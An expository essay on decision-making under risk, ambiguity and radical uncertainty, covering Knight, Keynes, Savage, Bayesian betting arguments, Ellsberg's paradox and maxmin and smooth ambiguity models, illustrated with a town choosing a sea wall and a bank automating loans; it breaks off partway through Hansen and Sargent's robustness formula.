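# Limits of algorithmic prediction and optimisation under radical uncertainty

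## What a decision needs before it can be optimised

Decision theory studies how a person or an organisation should choose when the result depends partly on things nobody controls. In its standard model, the decision-maker lists the available options and the events that might occur, assigns a probability to each event, and chooses the option with the best result on average. Public bodies use this method to appraise roads and flood defences, and insurers use it to set premiums. Much of what engineers call artificial intelligence automates it, using a program that estimates the probabilities from data and then searches for the option with the highest score.

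Optimising a decision requires a list of options, a list of possible futures, a probability for each future and a written measure of success. Many real decisions lack at least one of these, and economists have argued since 1921 about how widely the method applies. An algorithm needs the same inputs as a person calculating by hand, so the argument is also about which decisions people can delegate to machines.

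### The parts of a decision problem

An option is something the decision-maker could do. A state describes one way the world might turn out, in every respect that matters to the decision. A payoff is the gain or loss from a given option in a given state. Each state has a probability between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of all the states add up to 1. This condition is hard to meet because it requires a list of states that leaves nothing out.

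The last ingredient is utility, a number for how much the decision-maker values a payoff. It need not rise in step with money: losing a second million may hurt a small town more than losing the first did. The expected utility of an option *a* is then

EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

where *p*(*s*) is the probability of state *s*, *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of what option *a* yields in that state, and Σ means adding up over all the states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reduces the theory to a slogan: "choose the act with the highest expected utility."

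For example, a coastal town might have to choose between a low sea wall, a high one, and one built in stages, which starts modestly and can be raised later. Its engineers consider two states, a mild and a severe rise in sea level, and put the chance of a severe rise at 0.1. The costs below are invented, are in millions, and include construction and flood damage.

| Option | Mild rise | Severe rise | Expected cost if severe rise has probability 0.1 |
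|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 100 | 19 |
| High wall | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wall in stages | 20 | 70 | 25 |

The low wall's expected cost is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19, and the others are calculated the same way. If the town's only aim is the lowest expected cost, it builds the low wall.

If *p* is the probability of a severe rise, the expected cost in millions is 10 + 90*p* for the low wall, 20 + 50*p* for the staged wall, and 50 for the high wall regardless of *p*. The low wall is cheapest when *p* is below 0.25, the staged wall when it is between 0.25 and 0.6, and the high wall when it is above 0.6. The town therefore only needs to know which of these ranges the probability falls in. A small error near either threshold adds little to the expected cost, but a large error can add more. If the town uses 0.1 when the correct probability is 0.5, it builds the low wall at an expected cost of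 55 million, when the staged wall would have had an expected cost of 45 million.

Utility can change which option is best even when the probability stays the same. Suppose the town particularly wants to avoid large bills and scores each cost by its square, so that a lower score is better. At *p* = 0.1 the low wall now scores 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,090, the staged wall 850 and the high wall 2,500, so the staged wall is best. The council has to decide whether to score costs this way, because tide measurements cannot settle that question.

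### The same parts inside an algorithm

A bank that automates its lending faces a problem of the same form. Say it lends 1,000 at a time, gains 100 when a borrower repays, loses 900 when one defaults, and gains nothing when it refuses. The options are to lend or refuse, and the states are repayment and default. A predictor trained on the bank's old loans estimates an applicant's probability of default, *p*, from income, debts and similar data. The expected gain from lending is 100(1 − *p*) − 900*p*, or 100 − 1,000*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 0.1. The finished system therefore applies a single rule, which is to lend if the predicted probability of default is under 10 per cent.

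The gains and losses in that sum make up the objective function, the measure of success that engineers build an algorithm to maximise (or minimise, if it measures loss). Past data supplied only the probabilities. People at the bank chose the two options, decided that repayment and default were the only outcomes worth recording, and assigned a value to each. If they had cared about how a refusal affects the applicant, they would have had to include that too.

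Training has the same structure. The training program adjusts the predictor to reduce its average error over the *n* old loans as far as the program can. That average is an expected value in which each loan has a probability of 1/*n*. Some systems never produce an explicit probability. A program that learns by trial and error in a simulator, for example, may learn only which action earns the highest average score. But that average still depends on how often the simulator generates each situation, so the probabilities are built into the simulator's design.

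Each time, someone assumes that the relevant proportions will be similar in next year's cases and the recorded ones. This assumption is much older than machine learning, and the economist Frank Knight examined it at length.

### Knight's three kinds of probability

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) sorted probabilities by how people arrive at them. He called the first kind a priori. Anyone who knows that a die is perfect can work out that the chance of a six is one in six without having to throw it. He thought such cases almost never occur in business.

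Statistical probability comes from counting. Nobody can deduce from first principles how many buildings in a district will burn down next year, but an insurer can look up how many burned before. Buildings differ from one another far more than throws of a die do, so insurers divide them into finer classes and adjust the rate for a particular building when they have reason to think it safer or more dangerous than its class. A trained predictive model does much the same with more variables. Knight also pointed out that the count alone never gives us confidence that past proportions will hold in the future. We must also judge that whatever the classification leaves out varies without a pattern.

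Knight called the third kind an estimate. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory. The manufacturer calculates what he can, but he still has to judge how the extension will turn out, and there are too few similar cases to show how often such judgements are wrong. He will still feel more or less confident in his judgement, and may even express that confidence as a fraction. In Knight's account, he has then made two separate judgements, one about how the extension will turn out and one about how far to trust the first.

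Knight admitted that the line between counting and estimating is blurry. He wrote of "all gradations" between a uniform group of insurance cases and a wholly unique exercise of judgement, and doubted that either extreme ever occurs. One could tabulate how many factory extensions have succeeded, but he found it hard to imagine anyone acting on that table. He took the idea of grouping decisions by who made them more seriously, since firms do judge managers on their record and pay them accordingly. His third kind is therefore less sharply defined than later summaries suggest. Where someone keeps good records of enough similar cases, an estimate can turn into a statistic, as has partly happened with lenders' judgements of applicants.

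Knight distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty to explain profit. A business owner hires workers and buys materials at prices fixed beforehand, then sells the product later for whatever it fetches. If everyone could foresee that later price, rivals would bid up wages and materials until no profit was left. Known probabilities lead to the same result, and Knight wrote that measurable risk "is not in effect an uncertainty at all". Champagne makers, he observed, lose a steady share of their bottles to bursting, treat the loss as a fixed cost and pass it on to the customer. Where a single firm has too few cases for its losses to even out, insurance pools the cases of many firms. But no insurer can pool a judgement about a situation with no comparable cases. Somebody has to bear that kind of uncertainty, and whoever does receives the profit or loss.

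Knight conceded that when only a single decision is at stake, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable, because people treat their own estimate like any other odds. Later economists made much of this concession. In a policy brief from the coronavirus pandemic, the economist John Kay quotes LeRoy and Singell, who concluded in 1987 that Knight had believed all along that people act as if they have a probability for everything. Kay regards this as rewriting history. Knight's book gives some support to each side. He thought that business people form such probabilities, but he denied that the numbers measure anything outside the person who holds them, and he thought it "meaningless and fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that a judgement is correct.

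### Keynes on probabilities without numbers

John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability* in the same year and reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He treated a probability as a logical relation, the degree to which the evidence makes it reasonable to believe a conclusion. This degree need not have a numerical value. A thunderstorm makes a walker less likely to get home alive, but without statistics on lightning Keynes saw no way to say by how much. Sometimes the evidence doesn't even allow a comparison. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, it may not settle whether rain is more likely than dry weather, less likely or equally likely, and Keynes thought it sensible to decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella.

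An insurer can quote a price for a risk without knowing its probability. Insurers at Lloyd's of London would quote a price on practically anything, and Keynes had looked at their prices. In August 1912 they charged 60 per cent to cover a total loss if Woodrow Wilson won the American presidency, 30 per cent for Taft and 20 per cent for Roosevelt. These add up to 110, so a broker who sold equal amounts of all three was certain of a 10 per cent profit whoever won, provided he found customers at those rates. The rates did not have to measure each candidate's chances. Keynes's younger Cambridge colleague Frank Ramsey still rejected the doctrine that some probabilities have no numerical value. Ramsey (1922) compared Keynes to a surveyor who gives a mountain hidden in mist a "non-numerical height", when a mountain has a height whether or not anyone can see it. Keynes would answer that the chance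 of rain on given evidence is different, because there is nothing to measure beyond the evidence.

By the 1930s Keynes had turned to investment, where the gap matters more. *The General Theory of Employment* (Keynes, 1937) ranks examples by how uncertain they are. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. The most uncertain are the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the place of private owners of wealth in the society of 1970. He wrote of these, "We simply do not know."

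Keynes described three habits people rely on when they must act despite uncertainty. They treat the present as a better guide to the future than it has proved in the past. They assume that current prices correctly reflect future prospects, and they copy the majority because they think it may be better informed. The resulting conventions hold for a while but can then collapse without warning. A predictor trained on past records depends on something close to the first habit, however carefully its designers test it on other records from the same period.

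### Risk, ambiguity and radical uncertainty

The most uncertain items on Keynes's scale differ in a way he did not dwell on. Anyone in 1937 could list "war" and "no war" as the two possibilities, but could not assign a probability to either. Nobody can list all the possible fates of an invention, because they depend on later inventions that nobody has thought of yet.

Three terms distinguish these situations. Under *risk*, the decision-maker can list the states and knows their probabilities or can estimate them. Under *ambiguity*, the decision-maker can list the states, but the evidence does not determine a single probability for each. Under *radical uncertainty*, the decision-maker cannot list in advance some of the states that matter, and so cannot assign individual probabilities to those states.

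For the town, risk means having a long tide record that gives good grounds for putting the chance of a severe rise at 0.1. Ambiguity might mean that respectable studies put that chance anywhere between 0.05 and 0.4. Because this range includes 0.25, the low wall is best under some studies' estimates and the staged wall under others, and the formula provides no way to choose between the studies. Radical uncertainty is harder to illustrate, since any example becomes a listed possibility once someone gives it. Perhaps the ground under the town will sink for reasons no geologist has considered, or someone will invent a flood defence that makes all three walls obsolete. The table has no column for the sinking ground and no row for the invention, and a better estimate of *p* would not add them.

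Most economists use the term *Knightian uncertainty*, which does not clearly separate the last two cases. Knight defined uncertainty as the kind nobody can measure, which covers ambiguity. But he also allowed for events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them could hardly be called an error of judgement, and nobody had listed those futures. Kay also uses *radical uncertainty* more broadly, for any uncertainty that neither further information nor a probability distribution can resolve. His main example is the Covid-19 pandemic. Many people had expected a pandemic in general terms, but he argues that nobody could sensibly have given a probability for one starting in Wuhan in December 2019. By the narrower definitions, a pandemic that is listed as possible but has no probability is a case of ambiguity.

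More data or better modelling may narrow a range of probabilities, but someone has to think of a missing state before the model can include it. In *Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2018), the CRUISSE Network, a research group that the UK's research councils set up to study real decisions, advises great caution with optimisation when people cannot reliably agree on the probabilities, on whether the data are relevant, or on whether the model includes the right values and variables.

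### Handing the decision over

A contract that delegates a decision specifies in advance what another party must do in each state of the world. Whoever holds what contract theorists call residual control rights decides anything the contract does not cover. When people delegate a decision to an algorithm, they fix the options and the objective function in advance, and a program later computes the choice from data. Both methods require people to do part of the thinking before they know the facts. For this reason, the CRUISSE Network treats using an optimiser to explore courses of action as much less demanding than letting it make the choice, which is reliable only if people are confident that the model contains every relevant option and outcome.

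There are six main positions on what to do when a part is missing. Followers of the statistician Leonard Savage hold that probabilities are never missing, because anyone whose choices satisfy his consistency axioms already acts on some. A second group lets the decision-maker use a range of probabilities. A third designs algorithms that need no probabilities at the start and learn from results as they arrive. A fourth has tried to build a theory of states that nobody can list in advance. A fifth favours simple, adaptable plans and would give up the optimum for a plan that does tolerably well across many futures. Finally, contract theorists study who should have the authority to fill the gaps once they appear.

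## The view that every uncertainty can be given a probability

Bayesians reply to Knight and Keynes that a probability measures how strongly a particular person believes something, so it exists whenever someone has an opinion, however little evidence they have. When new evidence arrives, they revise the probability using the theorem of Thomas Bayes, the eighteenth-century clergyman they are named after. If they are right, the town can always supply a value for *p*, and the expected-utility formula applies to wars and inventions as well as to fire insurance.

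### Probabilities as betting odds

Frank Ramsey objected in 1922 to Keynes's probabilities without numbers. His essay *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, proposed finding the numbers by looking at what people will risk on a belief. The less sure travellers at a crossroads are of the way, the further they will go across the fields to ask someone. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently reached a similar view. His *La prévision* (1937) identified a person's degree of belief with the odds at which she would take either side of a bet. For example, if she would pay 30 for a bet that returns 100 if it rains tomorrow, and would as readily sell the bet at that price, her probability of rain is 0.3.

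Defining probability as a personal degree of belief allows events that happen only once to have probabilities, which defining it as a long-run frequency does not. *On rereading Savage* (2021) uses Donald Trump's re-election in 2024 as an example. People bet on it, so they must have had some probability for it, and these probabilities were personal because people's beliefs differed.

If a person's odds break the rules of probability, she will regard as fair a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set a Dutch book. A customer who thought all three of the Lloyd's prices in 1912 fair, and bought all three policies, would have paid 110 to receive 100. Other cases are harder to spot. Suppose an engineer gives a probability of 0.2 that the next flood will come from the sea within a year, 0.3 that it will come from the river within a year, and 0.4 that it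 will come from one or the other within a year. The last figure should be 0.5, because the two events cannot both happen. A bookmaker sells her a bet on the sea for 20 and a bet on the river for 30, and buys from her a bet on either for 40, with each bet paying 100. She has paid 50 and received 40, and if she wins a bet she owes the 100 back to the bookmaker, so she loses 10 whatever happens.

| Next flood | Her bet on the sea | Her bet on the river | The bet she sold on either | Total |
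|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the sea | +80 | −30 | −60 | −10 |
| From the river | −20 | +70 | −60 | −10 |
| Neither within the year | −20 | −30 | +40 | −10 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a recipe like this for breaking each basic rule of probability: that no probability is negative, that a certainty has probability 1, and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. Lehman and Kemeny separately proved the converse in 1955. Roughly, if a person's odds follow the rules, no finite set of bets at those odds can guarantee her a loss.

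The engineer can refuse to bet. A careless bookmaker might also offer her the same three bets the other way round, and then she would be certain to gain 10. The philosopher Alan Hájek deals with the reversed bets by assuming that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones, in which case someone with consistent odds would also take them and gain 10. Mathematical theorems are a harder problem, because a theorem is true in every state and any odds on it short of certainty expose her to a sure loss, yet someone who has not seen the proof has good reason to be less than certain.

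Ramsey mentioned the sure loss only in passing, and both he and de Finetti thought the real fault was inconsistency. In the table, the separate bets on the sea and the river together pay the same as the single bet on either one happening. The engineer has therefore valued the same thing at both 50 and 40, which is a mistake even if no bookmaker takes advantage of it.

Kay objects to basing a theory of rational behaviour on gambling. He argues that sensible people turn down most bets because whoever offers one probably knows more than they do. Ramsey had answered part of this objection in 1926, when he pointed out that anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run. His answer works for decisions people cannot avoid, but less well for questions on which they never have to act, because they can say "I don't know" without losing anything by it.

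### Savage's theorem

The American statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a revised edition of a 1954 book, derived a person's probabilities from her preferences between options, without using bookmakers or money. An option in his theory is a list of what she gets in each state, like a row of the town's table. He assumed that she can rank any two such rows, and that she never prefers row A to row B, B to C, and C to A.

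Savage's best-known postulate comes from what he called the sure-thing principle. He illustrated it with a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy now without waiting to find out. In the formal version, if two options yield the same outcome in some state, changing that shared outcome should not change which option is preferred. Suppose the town adds a state in which the harbour closes and every wall costs 30. If the council prefers the low wall to the staged one, it should still prefer the low wall when that shared cost changes from 30 to 300.

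The remaining postulates are more technical. A person's preference between two payoffs must not depend on the state of the world, so payoffs must be described fully. Someone choosing whether to buy a bathing suit or a tennis racket for a picnic may prefer the suit only if there is water nearby, so Savage treated buying the suit as an option and "a refreshing swim with friends" as the payoff. If she would rather stake a prize on one event than another, that choice must not depend on the size of the prize, and at least one prize must be worth having. Finally, she must be able to divide the world into pieces so small that adding any one of them to the less probable of two events still leaves it less probable. Savage thought a long enough series of coin tosses would provide such a division.

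An engineer's preferences between bets with the same prize can determine her probability for a severe rise. Ten tosses of a coin she considers fair can produce 1,024 equally likely sequences. If she would rather bet on a severe rise than on any 102 of those sequences, but would rather bet on 103 sequences than on the rise, her probability is between 102/1,024 and 103/1,024, or about 0.1. More tosses can make this range as narrow as required. Savage proved that his postulates fix exactly one set of probabilities in this way. He then derived a utility scale, unique apart from its zero point and unit, such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

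A council that is almost certain the sea will fall, and chooses accordingly, can satisfy every postulate, because nothing in the proof refers to how often coasts flood. Savage treated the postulates, like logic, as a way "to police my own decisions for consistency". He did not see how he could refute someone who knowingly broke them because they offended her taste. He could only report that when he caught himself preferring *f* to *g*, *g* to *h* and *h* to *f*, he felt as uncomfortable as when he caught himself in a contradiction, and that one of the three preferences then disappeared.

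### How economists used it against Knight

Economists welcomed the result. *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics* (Zappia, 2022) recounts that Jacob Marschak had adapted expected utility for economists in 1950 but excluded cases in which people do not think they know the probabilities, which he identified with Knight's uncertainty. Savage's theorem removed the exclusion, and by 1961 leading books on decision theory and business statistics had adopted his framework. Zappia attributes some of this success to Savage's links with the Cowles Commission, a research group that wanted to rebuild economics on mathematical postulates that nobody would object to.

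By the 1960s Milton Friedman, who had written with Savage at Chicago, was telling students of price theory that he did not think Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty was valid. "We may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event," he wrote, in a passage that Kay quotes. Friedman was recommending a way for economists to predict behaviour. Savage was less confident about using the theory that way. He called his postulates "crude and shallow" as an account of what people actually do, and said they were practical only within suitable limits.

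### Rules that no other rule beats

The statistician Abraham Wald reached Bayesian methods in the 1940s without assuming that anyone has personal probabilities. He compared decision rules, which specify what to choose for each set of data that might come in, by their average loss, calculated separately for each possible state of the world. One rule dominates another if its average loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. If there are finitely many states and options, and the decision-maker may also choose by lottery, Wald's complete class theorem shows that every undominated rule is Bayesian, meaning that it has the lowest expected loss for some assignment of probabilities to the states. With infinitely many states, and under further technical conditions, the undominated rules are Bayesian rules or limits of them.

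Suppose a contractor offers the town a fourth wall, which costs 40 million after a mild rise and 65 million after a severe one. None of the original three walls is cheaper in both states, but no value of *p* makes the new wall the best choice, because it beats the staged wall only when *p* is above 0.8 and the high wall only when *p* is below 0.4. By the theorem, some option must therefore dominate it. One such option is to toss a fair coin to choose between the staged wall and the high wall, which costs an average of 35 million after a mild rise and 60 million after a severe one, 5 million less than the new wall in each state.

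The council can therefore reject the fourth wall without looking at a tide record. The theorem does not settle which of the other three to choose, since each is best for some value of *p*. The council might choose one of them by another method, such as guarding against the worst case, without ever holding the probabilities that would justify the choice. Savage thought that careful study of undominated rules leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities, but he did not mean this as a mathematical claim.

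### Stating the odds and correcting them

The practical case for the Bayesian view is that the town cannot avoid choosing, since leaving the shore bare is also a choice. If the council builds the low wall to minimise expected cost, it is acting as though *p* were below 0.25. Building the high wall for the same reason implies a *p* above 0.6. Bayesians argue that the council should write down its value of *p* so that other people can dispute it.

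An observer must already know the council's utilities to infer *p* from its choice of wall. If the council builds in stages and cares only about expected cost, its *p* is between 0.25 and 0.6. If it instead minimises the expected square of the cost, the same choice implies a *p* between about 0.06 and 0.47. Savage's method of staking the same prize on different events avoids this difficulty, and so does asking the engineers directly.

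Once the engineers have stated a probability, the town can score it. A common penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who believes *q* but reports *r* expects a penalty of

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

which is smallest when *r* equals *q*. She does best by reporting what she believes.

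De Finetti later used penalties like this in place of bets, which gives a version of the Dutch book argument without a bookmaker. Suppose an engineer forecasts 0.3 for a severe rise and 0.9 for a mild one, when one of the two must happen. Her total penalty is 1.30 if the rise is severe and 0.10 if it is mild. Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 would have given lower penalties in both cases, 1.28 and 0.08.

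Under Bayes's theorem, new evidence multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by the ratio of how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true to how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Suppose that in any year a tide above a certain mark is three times as likely if the sea is heading for a severe rise as if it is not, and that this holds independently from year to year. After five years with such tides, an engineer who started at a probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, reaches odds of 27 to 1, or a probability of 0.96. A colleague who started at 0.5 reaches 243 to 1, or a probability above 0.99, so the two now nearly agree. This agreement requires both to accept the factor of three and neither to start at zero, and the town may need its wall before the five years are over.

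### Probabilities for what nobody has thought of

Bayesians have three ways to allow for possibilities they haven't thought of. The simplest is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", to the list and give it a probability, as the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 for scientific theories. The town might give it 0.02 and scale the other two states down to 0.882 and 0.098, so that the probabilities still add up to 1. If someone later thinks of a new possibility, its probability comes out of the 0.02.

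The council doesn't know what the walls would cost in the unlisted state, but it can work out how large the difference would have to be to change its choice. Counting only the two listed states, the low wall's expected cost is now 5.88 million lower than the staged wall's. The staged wall would have the lower expected cost overall only if it were more than 294 million cheaper in the unlisted state, since 0.02 × 294 = 5.88. Theorists of unawareness doubt that anyone has grounds for giving that state a probability of 0.02, or for guessing costs in a state that nobody has described.

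Bayesians deal with disagreement between experts by averaging over models. If the chance of a severe rise is 0.05 in one respectable study and 0.4 in another, a Bayesian gives each study a probability of being right and takes the weighted average. Equal weights give 0.225, which favours the low wall. A weight of 0.6 on the more pessimistic study gives 0.26, which favours the staged wall. The method always produces an answer, but here it depends on weights that somebody had to choose. Later data will shift the weights towards whichever study predicts better. If both studies are wrong, the weights usually settle on the less inaccurate one, and nothing in the calculation shows that it is also wrong.

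In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed extending averaging to every pattern a computer program could generate. His prior gives each program of *n* bits a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. If a computable process generates the data, the expected total squared error of the predictions stays below a fixed limit, however long the data continue. That limit grows with the length of the shortest program for the process.

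No computer can calculate this prior exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually produce output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can answer such questions. The weights also depend on the programming language, which can matter a great deal when data are scarce. The prior covers only patterns in what people have chosen to record, so a town that records only tides will not learn from it that the ground is sinking.

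### The disputed postulates

Savage assumed that a person can rank any two options. Keynes's walker, who could not say whether rain was more likely than not, would have rejected this assumption. Indecision also differs from indifference. If a councillor were exactly indifferent between the low wall and the staged one, taking a thousand off the price of the staged wall should make her prefer it, but an undecided councillor will usually remain undecided. Savage considered allowing for pairs that a person cannot compare. He guessed that this was "a blind alley" which would take away much of the theory's power and make it hardly more realistic, though he conceded that only someone who explored it with enthusiasm could find out. The usual Bayesian reply is that the councillor must vote for something, but she may have had no definite ranking before she voted.

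The French economist Maurice Allais argued against the sure-thing principle in the early 1950s using choices like these, in which one ticket drawn from 100 determines the prize in dollars.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| B | 0 | 2,500,000 | 500,000 |
| C | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2,500,000 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B and also D to C. The two pairs differ only in the last column, where both options in each pair pay the same, so the principle forbids this combination. Savage made the same choices at first, but after setting the problem out by tickets he decided that he had made a mistake and reversed his preference between C and D. People who stand by their choices reply that a guaranteed fortune has a value that a column-by-column comparison misses. A Bayesian can accommodate them by counting the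 regret of having thrown away a certainty as part of B's payoff on ticket 1. But if anyone may redescribe a payoff whenever a choice looks inconsistent, the postulates no longer rule anything out. Daniel Ellsberg found in 1961 that people also break the principle when, unlike in Allais's problem, they do not know the probabilities. Zappia's *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg paradox and the debate on subjective probabilities* follows Savage's part in the debate about this finding.

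Even someone who accepts every postulate may ask why consistent choices should turn out well. A council that uses a probability of 0.01 and one that uses 0.9 can be equally consistent, but at least one of them will build the wrong wall. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) gives a condition under which maximising expected utility does lead to good results. He treats every probability as the output of a method that turns selected features of a case into a number. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87 per cent risk of breast cancer, a figure that presumably came from records of women with the same genetic mutation. Doctors who had grouped women differently might have given her a different figure. Even the usual odds at roulette depend on what the predictor leaves out, and in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon beat those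 odds in casinos with a device that predicted the wheel better.

Höltgen argues that calibration makes such numbers useful. Probabilities for a set of events are calibrated when they add up to the number of events that occur. Suppose the bank from the earlier example lends to 200 people whose probabilities of default add up to 12. If 12 of them default, the bank earns 188 × 100 − 12 × 900 = 8,000, exactly the total it expected, whichever 12 they are. Höltgen proves that the actual total matches the expected total whenever the forecasts are calibrated within each group of cases with the same stakes, and approximately matches it when they are nearly calibrated. When the forecasts are calibrated in this way, the policy with the higher expected utility also produces more actual utility.

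Savage's postulates do not guarantee calibration, and a person can be calibrated without having heard of them. Calibration also requires many cases, because the probabilities must add up to the number of events that occur, and a single forecast can do this only if it is 0 or 1. A forecast of 0.1 for one town's coast therefore cannot be calibrated by itself. A town that builds one wall cannot check its forecast by comparing these totals, though a national agency that pays for hundreds of similar walls could.

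## The view that a range of probabilities is enough

Even if the town cannot check a forecast of 0.1, its evidence may rule out 0.01 and 0.9. Theorists of ambiguity start from here. They assume that the town can list the possible states, and they look for a rule that identifies a best option even when the town keeps every probability its evidence supports. Their central example comes from Ellsberg (1961), *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*.

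### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the bettor does not know. Someone will draw one ball. The table gives the payment in dollars for each colour.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| On black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| On red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| On black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

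Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. Each time they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know, 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for black or yellow. The chance of winning on black could be anything from 0 to 60 in 90.

No single assignment of probabilities fits both choices. If the bettor maximises expected utility and prefers red to black, then P(red) > P(black). If she prefers black or yellow to red or yellow, then P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow). Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first inequality. The contradiction does not depend on how she values money, because all four bets have the same two prizes. Her choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, since the two decisions differ only in what both bets pay on yellow.

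Ellsberg thought many reasonable people do not want to follow Savage's postulates here, and he called their behaviour "deliberate and orderly". *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) surveys the experiments that followed. In 1979 MacCrimmon and Larsson offered people urns of 100 balls and varied the share of red balls from 20 to 50 per cent. The contradictory pair of choices was most common when the share was 33 per cent, close to Ellsberg's figure. Other researchers found the same dislike of unknown odds among actuaries and insurance underwriters.

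The dislike of unknown chances shrinks considerably when people price each bet separately instead of comparing two side by side, and it can reverse when the chance of winning is small. Ellsberg expected that a significant number of people would pass up a known 10 per cent chance of a prize for an unknown chance that might be much higher, and several later experiments found similar behaviour.

### Judging each option by its least favourable probability

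In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proposed that a person with too little information to form one prior considers a set of them, *C*, and judges each option by the prior that makes it look worst. The value of option *a* is then

V(*a*) = min over *p* in *C* of Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

and she chooses the option with the highest value, which is why economists call the rule maxmin. For Ellsberg's urn, let *C* contain every prior that gives red a probability of 1/3, and let the prize have a utility of 1. The bet on red is worth 1/3. The bet on black is worth 0, because in the worst case all 60 unknown balls are yellow. The bet on red or yellow is worth 1/3, because in the worst case they are all black, and the bet on black or yellow is worth 2/3. These values produce both of the usual choices. A much narrower set would do the same, provided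 that the probability of black can fall on either side of 1/3.

Like Savage, Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their formula from conditions on preferences. They replaced the usual condition of independence with two others. First, if someone prefers one bet to another, she must still prefer it after both are mixed, in the same proportions, with the same sure prize. Second, if she is indifferent between two bets, she must like a lottery between them at least as much as either one. For example, she may be indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them protects her against the unknown proportion, because her chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the urn contains. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone who satisfies these and some standard conditions ranks options by the maxmin formula for some set of priors, and that her preferences determine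 the set unless she is indifferent between all options.

The value of such protection also answers an objection that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa made in 1961. He argued that anyone who makes the usual choices should prefer a coin toss between her two preferred bets to a coin toss between the two she rejected. But both coin tosses win with probability 1/2 whatever colour comes up, so he concluded that something in her preferences must be wrong. Under maxmin, her preferences between single bets need not carry over to coin tosses. The rejected bets are worth 0 and 1/3 separately, but a coin toss between them is worth 1/2, because the ambiguity in one cancels the ambiguity in the other.

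Suppose studies put the chance of a severe rise in sea level anywhere between 0.1 and 0.7. The expected cost of the low and staged walls rises with that chance, while the high wall costs the same at any probability. At 0.7, the expected cost is 73 million for the low wall, 55 million for the staged wall and 50 million for the high wall, so a council that follows maxmin builds the high wall. Because no probability in the range is worse than 0.7 for any of the walls, the council makes the same choice as a Bayesian who puts the chance at 0.7. In the urn example, the least favourable prior changes with the bet, so no Bayesian can make the usual choices there.

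The low end of the town's range has no effect on this decision, so a range from 0.69 to 0.7 would lead to the same wall as a range from 0.1 to 0.7. Ellsberg's own rule was less severe, giving some weight to a person's best estimate and the rest to the worst case among the estimates she could not confidently rule out. If the council's best estimate is 0.2 and it weights the two equally, the low wall scores (28 + 73)/2 = 50.5, the high wall 50 and the staged wall 42.5, so it builds in stages.

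### Giving less weight to extreme probabilities

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) let every prior in the range count. Their smooth model gives each prior *p*ᵢ a weight *m*ᵢ, which measures how plausible the person finds it, and scores an option by

W(*a*) = Σ *m*ᵢ × φ(Σ *p*ᵢ(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*))

where φ is a curve that flattens as it rises. The flattening means that a bad expected result under one prior counts for more than an equally large improvement under another. If φ is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility with the averaged prior.

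Machina and Siniscalchi work through the urn example for someone who thinks the 60 unknown balls are either all black or all yellow, gives each case equal weight, and has the square root as her φ. The bet on red scores √(1/3) = 0.577. The bet on black has an expected utility of 2/3 in one case and 0 in the other, so it scores ½√(2/3) = 0.408. The bet on red or yellow scores 0.789 and the bet on black or yellow scores 0.816. She therefore makes the usual choices, preferring red to black, and black or yellow to red or yellow. The rule is less severe than maxmin, but it requires her to put weights on the priors. If she had no grounds for a single probability of a severe rise, a critic can ask what grounds she has for weighting each possible probability. Her choices between ordinary bets also do not always reveal these weights.

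The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent start from a single reference model, *q*, which the decision-maker trusts up to a point. She imagines an opponent who picks the probabilities to hurt her but pays a penalty for moving away from *q*. The value of an option is

V(*a*) = min over *p* of [Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*) + θ × Σ *p*(*s*) × log(*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*))]

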